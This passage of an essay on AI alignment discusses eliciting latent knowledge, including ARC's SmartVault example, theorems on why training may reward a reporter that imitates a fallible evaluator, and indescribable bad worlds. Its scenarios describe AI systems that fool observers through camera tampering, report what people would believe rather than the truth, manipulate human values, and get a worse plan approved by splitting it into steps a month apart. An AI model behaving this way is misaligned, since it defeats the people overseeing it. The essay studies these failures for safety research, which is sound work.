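A permissive company might allow any change that isn't determinately for the worse. This avoids favouring the status quo, but the company can still end up worse off. It can move from A to C and then from C to B, because both comparisons are open, even though the director would score B below A after every presentation. An AI system could get B signed by proposing the two changes a month apart. To prevent this, the company would have to keep a record of the options it had given up and refuse anything determinately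 worse than one of them.

### Asking the AI for facts instead

Asking the AI system only for plain facts, and leaving the evaluation to people, reduces the need for verdicts. This is the idea behind *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's locks and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

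A video can look good after a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake. But if the AI system predicted the video by first predicting the theft, then in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People could then reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

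Developers would train the reporter on easy cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The *direct translator* converts what the AI system has worked out into terms that people use.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

They disagree only when the evidence would fool a person, which is when people need the reporter. The human simulator also predicts what a person would say, but that person has been shown a poor presentation of the facts.

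The 2021 report explains why informing people better might not be enough. Suppose a human operator tampers with the camera, using one of a hundred software vulnerabilities, and labels the result herself. An ordinary observer might check three other vulnerabilities and miss the tampering. A reporter that simulated a very thorough observer would get the label right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics. However, training a network to predict well may take far fewer resources than producing explanations people can follow, so people might never catch up with the resources available. If that is right, fully informing an evaluator would take a lot of resources even for questions that have one answer.

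### How much ambiguity ARC accepts

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call *narrow elicitation*. They want answers to questions that people already understand, when the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening. They count a reporter as failing only if its answer is unambiguously wrong and the AI system both understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong. The question "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far outside this scope.

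Their examples show how they treat unclear cases. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute. People might argue about whether it is still the same chair, and the reporter doesn't have to settle that. But it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. In another example, people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. If ten guests come down with flu after a party, the reporter may say that miasma was present, because the word refers to something real behind that pattern of illness. It shouldn't say so if the guests fell ill because a terrorist poisoned them.

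The same approach covers human welfare. People normally look healthy on camera because they are healthy, but they might also look healthy because someone has replaced them with actors or because tiny computers are controlling their neurons. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others without having to explain the technology. Christiano and colleagues add that if it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. In terms of the agreement rule, they would treat an open verdict on those questions as a reason to reject the plan.

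Researchers questioned this in the discussion of ARC's announcement. Mark Xu, one of the report's three authors, wrote that there is no ambiguity about whether a room contains a diamond, though there may be about whether a person could detect it. Ramana Kumar doubted that the two questions could have different answers. The reply was that it is easy to construct cases in which the diamond is definitely there and no sequence of human actions would reveal it. This seems right, and it means that the standard for such questions is the state of the room, not anybody's informed opinion. Charlie Steiner was content to rely on judgments that people are basically competent to make, but worried about assuming they are competent to make every judgment of interest until something goes wrong. Even what counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people categorise the world, and a system that optimises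 hard may find the cases where that matters.

The plan still requires somebody to make value judgments eventually. Christiano and colleagues suggest a chain of delegation. A person considers possible versions of herself a day from now, asks the AI system plain questions about them, and picks the one she would most trust to decide. For example, if one version has missed a meal because of what the AI did, she might prefer another. The chosen version picks a later one, and so on, until someone in the chain understands enough to judge the far future. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors could accumulate and that the chain might not lead anywhere good, but point out that people already rely on their future selves in this way. That is a fair reply to the objection that the chain adds a new risk, but the end point still depends on the route, as with the director who could raise or lower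 her weight on losses in small steps.

An AI system could also influence the chain in ways people wouldn't notice. In the report's example, someone watches a ten-second paperclip advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later devotes her life to making paperclips. Narrow elicitation wouldn't flag the advertisement as manipulation. Christiano and colleagues would instead rely on such influences being rare unless somebody selects them. Beforehand, she has no preference among the thousands of advertisements she might have seen. If nearly all of them would leave her uninterested in paperclips, the AI system should discount the one future in which she loves paperclips.

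This works like a majority vote among presentations, and it can go wrong. If people could stay sane in only one kind of atmosphere, most possible atmospheres would slowly drive them mad, and the majority result would be madness. The suggested correction is to give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. Wei Dai asked whether the method would also filter out good arguments. The reply was that it would filter out anything that significantly changed a person's values unless she specifically wanted it. She can choose to listen to a friend, but if she can't tell whether the friend is helping or manipulating her, the method won't help her find out.

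### Why training might not produce an honest reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, networks of arrows connecting facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its score. In the simplest example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody observes it directly, so developers can't score answers about sunshine against the truth.

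They define an answer y about a fact Y as honest if the agent considers no other value more probable, given what it has observed, o:

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ

Here P represents the agent's beliefs. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent that can work out the answer will be honest exactly when it is truthful, so it seems developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers.

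Two theorems about *robustly capable* agents limit this hope. A robustly capable agent is one that scores as well as possible under every set of conditions in question.

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will copy the evaluator, including the mistakes.
2. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes under some other conditions, training may still produce an agent that copies the evaluator instead of an honest one.

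Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty. If she wrongly passes ten with the same kind of fault, an honest agent agrees with her 990 times and an agent that imitates her agrees 1,000 times, so training favours the imitator. If she labels all 1,000 correctly, both agents agree with her every time, so the scores don't determine which one the developers get. They would find out only when the agent encountered a fault too subtle for her to notice.

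The second theorem shows that training *may* go wrong, but not how likely this is. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any agent over another that performs equally well. Real methods might favour simpler or faster agents, and Christiano and colleagues look for ways to bias training towards the direct translator. The result covers methods that depend only on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out inspecting the inside of the network. Developers therefore have to find something other than good performance that makes training favour honesty.

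*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* diagnoses the human simulator differently. On this reading, the reporter fails because it reasons for itself instead of using the knowledge in the rest of the AI system, so it isn't *capable* of answering harder questions. Its aim of satisfying people isn't the problem. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that keeps its capabilities but applies them to the wrong goal. Both faults would produce the same wrong answer about the diamond, but they might need different repairs.

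The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. "Is the diamond in the room?" nearly meets this condition, but "Is this contract reckless?" doesn't if the director means different things by "reckless" after different briefings. Friedl and colleagues wonder what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in the agent's picture of the world. Their result is therefore separate from indeterminacy, since developers may be unable to guarantee that people will hear the answer even when a question has only one.

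### Worlds that nobody could describe

Anyone who uses narrow elicitation has to accept that important things may happen that people can't even ask about. *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (Oxford University Press, 2017) contrasts this with ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know whether the number of *T. rex* that ever lived was odd or even, but anyone can ask the question. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Hofweber (2018) considers whether some truths are beyond what creatures like us could think or say.

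Such truths would be a problem for the agreement rule if some of them were terrible. *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (Armstrong, 2019) uses "hellworld" for a world that is very bad by human values, even if it looks wonderful. Armstrong thinks it must be possible for the bad parts to be too complex to describe to us. People would then approve of the world after every presentation they could follow, and it would count as determinately good under the rule. So if there are such worlds, unanimous informed approval can be mistaken.

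Armstrong thinks a trustworthy AI system could at least summarise the problem. Human values come from humans by some procedure, however complicated, so the system could name the value that the world violates and the step in the procedure that produced that value. If even this were impossible, he finds it hard to see how the world could be against our values at all. As a possible counterexample, one reader said he could recognise bad art without being able to explain why. Armstrong answered that this was what he feared.

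His argument is convincing for values that people already have, but weaker for values they would acquire only after a long idealisation. The director couldn't check a summary such as "This world violates something you would come to care about after a thousand years of thought", so she would have to trust the system. A fuller explanation might not help, because it could change her values. Armstrong thinks we could hear only a small share of all possible descriptions without fundamentally changing our values. When a reader asked for evidence, the reply was to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture. If presentations that change her values are inadmissible, the explanation she needs may be ruled out, and if they are admissible, her verdict may become open.

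Steiner has argued the corresponding claim about good futures, that there are no indescribable heavens. He thinks that if a future is good, it is good for reasons that would make sense to him, perhaps after a second look or with the help of tools whose reasoning he could follow. If it still seemed weird and bad after that, people had probably made a mistake. He contrasts ethics with physics, where the truth may be too complicated for a human mind. Ethical views change because people live and grow, so he sees no sense in a "true ethics" beyond all human understanding.

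Critics replied that people's standards can change in ways they don't foresee. Someone who only counts apples would gladly trade one good apple for two with worms, until she learned to notice worms. But she can easily be told about worms, so the example only shows that she has something left to learn. A harder example involves two populations that differ by one gene. After reflection, members of one think that the people they imagine have moral value, and members of the other don't, so each group's heaven could be the other's hell. Both worlds can still be fully described, so the example shows that people can disagree permanently. It doesn't show that a heaven could be impossible to describe.

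Steiner's position is more convincing as a policy than as a proof. Refusing futures that nobody can explain might mean missing something wonderful, but accepting them would remove one of the few checks people have on a system that is wrong or deceptive. He also concedes that there is no single standard for what counts as explainable. A world acceptable under one standard and terrible under another could look like an indescribably bad one.

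### When an open verdict matters

Many of the most urgent safety questions seem to have determinate answers. If an AI system has disabled a sensor or moved $2 million of the company's money into an outsider's account, the director will object no matter what order she learns the details in. She doesn't have to understand how the system did it, either. In the discussion of ARC's report, Ajeya Cotra gave the example of a robber who steals a diamond using technology that no human could follow. People can still understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

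Open verdicts can be harmless too. If the director would approve two contracts after every presentation and only their ranking is open, the company can sign either. Steiner argues more broadly that doubt about whether a world is bad limits how bad it can be, much as hard choices tend to matter less. That is often true when two options are nearly equal. Contract C is a counterexample, because the director would give it 10 after one presentation and 3 after another. She would care a great deal each time, and the verdict would still be open.

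A lenient standard would accept any answer that the evaluator could defensibly agree with after at least one way of learning the facts. Its defenders can say that such an answer is at least not unambiguously bad, which may be good enough for answers that come up in ordinary work. The standard is riskier when a system searches for plans that will pass it. If one plan in 100,000 is disastrous but looks attractive when presented in one particular way, a human adviser might never come across it. A system that compared every plan by its best presentation could choose it first.

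Choosing how a civilisation should develop is harder. People may give open verdicts on whether to alter their own minds, for example, or which forms of artificial life to create. Christiano and colleagues hope to postpone such questions while AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser. Postponing them makes sense because nobody has to answer now and later generations may have better tools. But the schools and AI advisers that children grow up with in the meantime will affect what they eventually decide. Competition might also force some choices early, and these could be harder to revisit than a one-year contract, which a company can reconsider when it expires, because people who have altered what they care about may no longer want to choose again.
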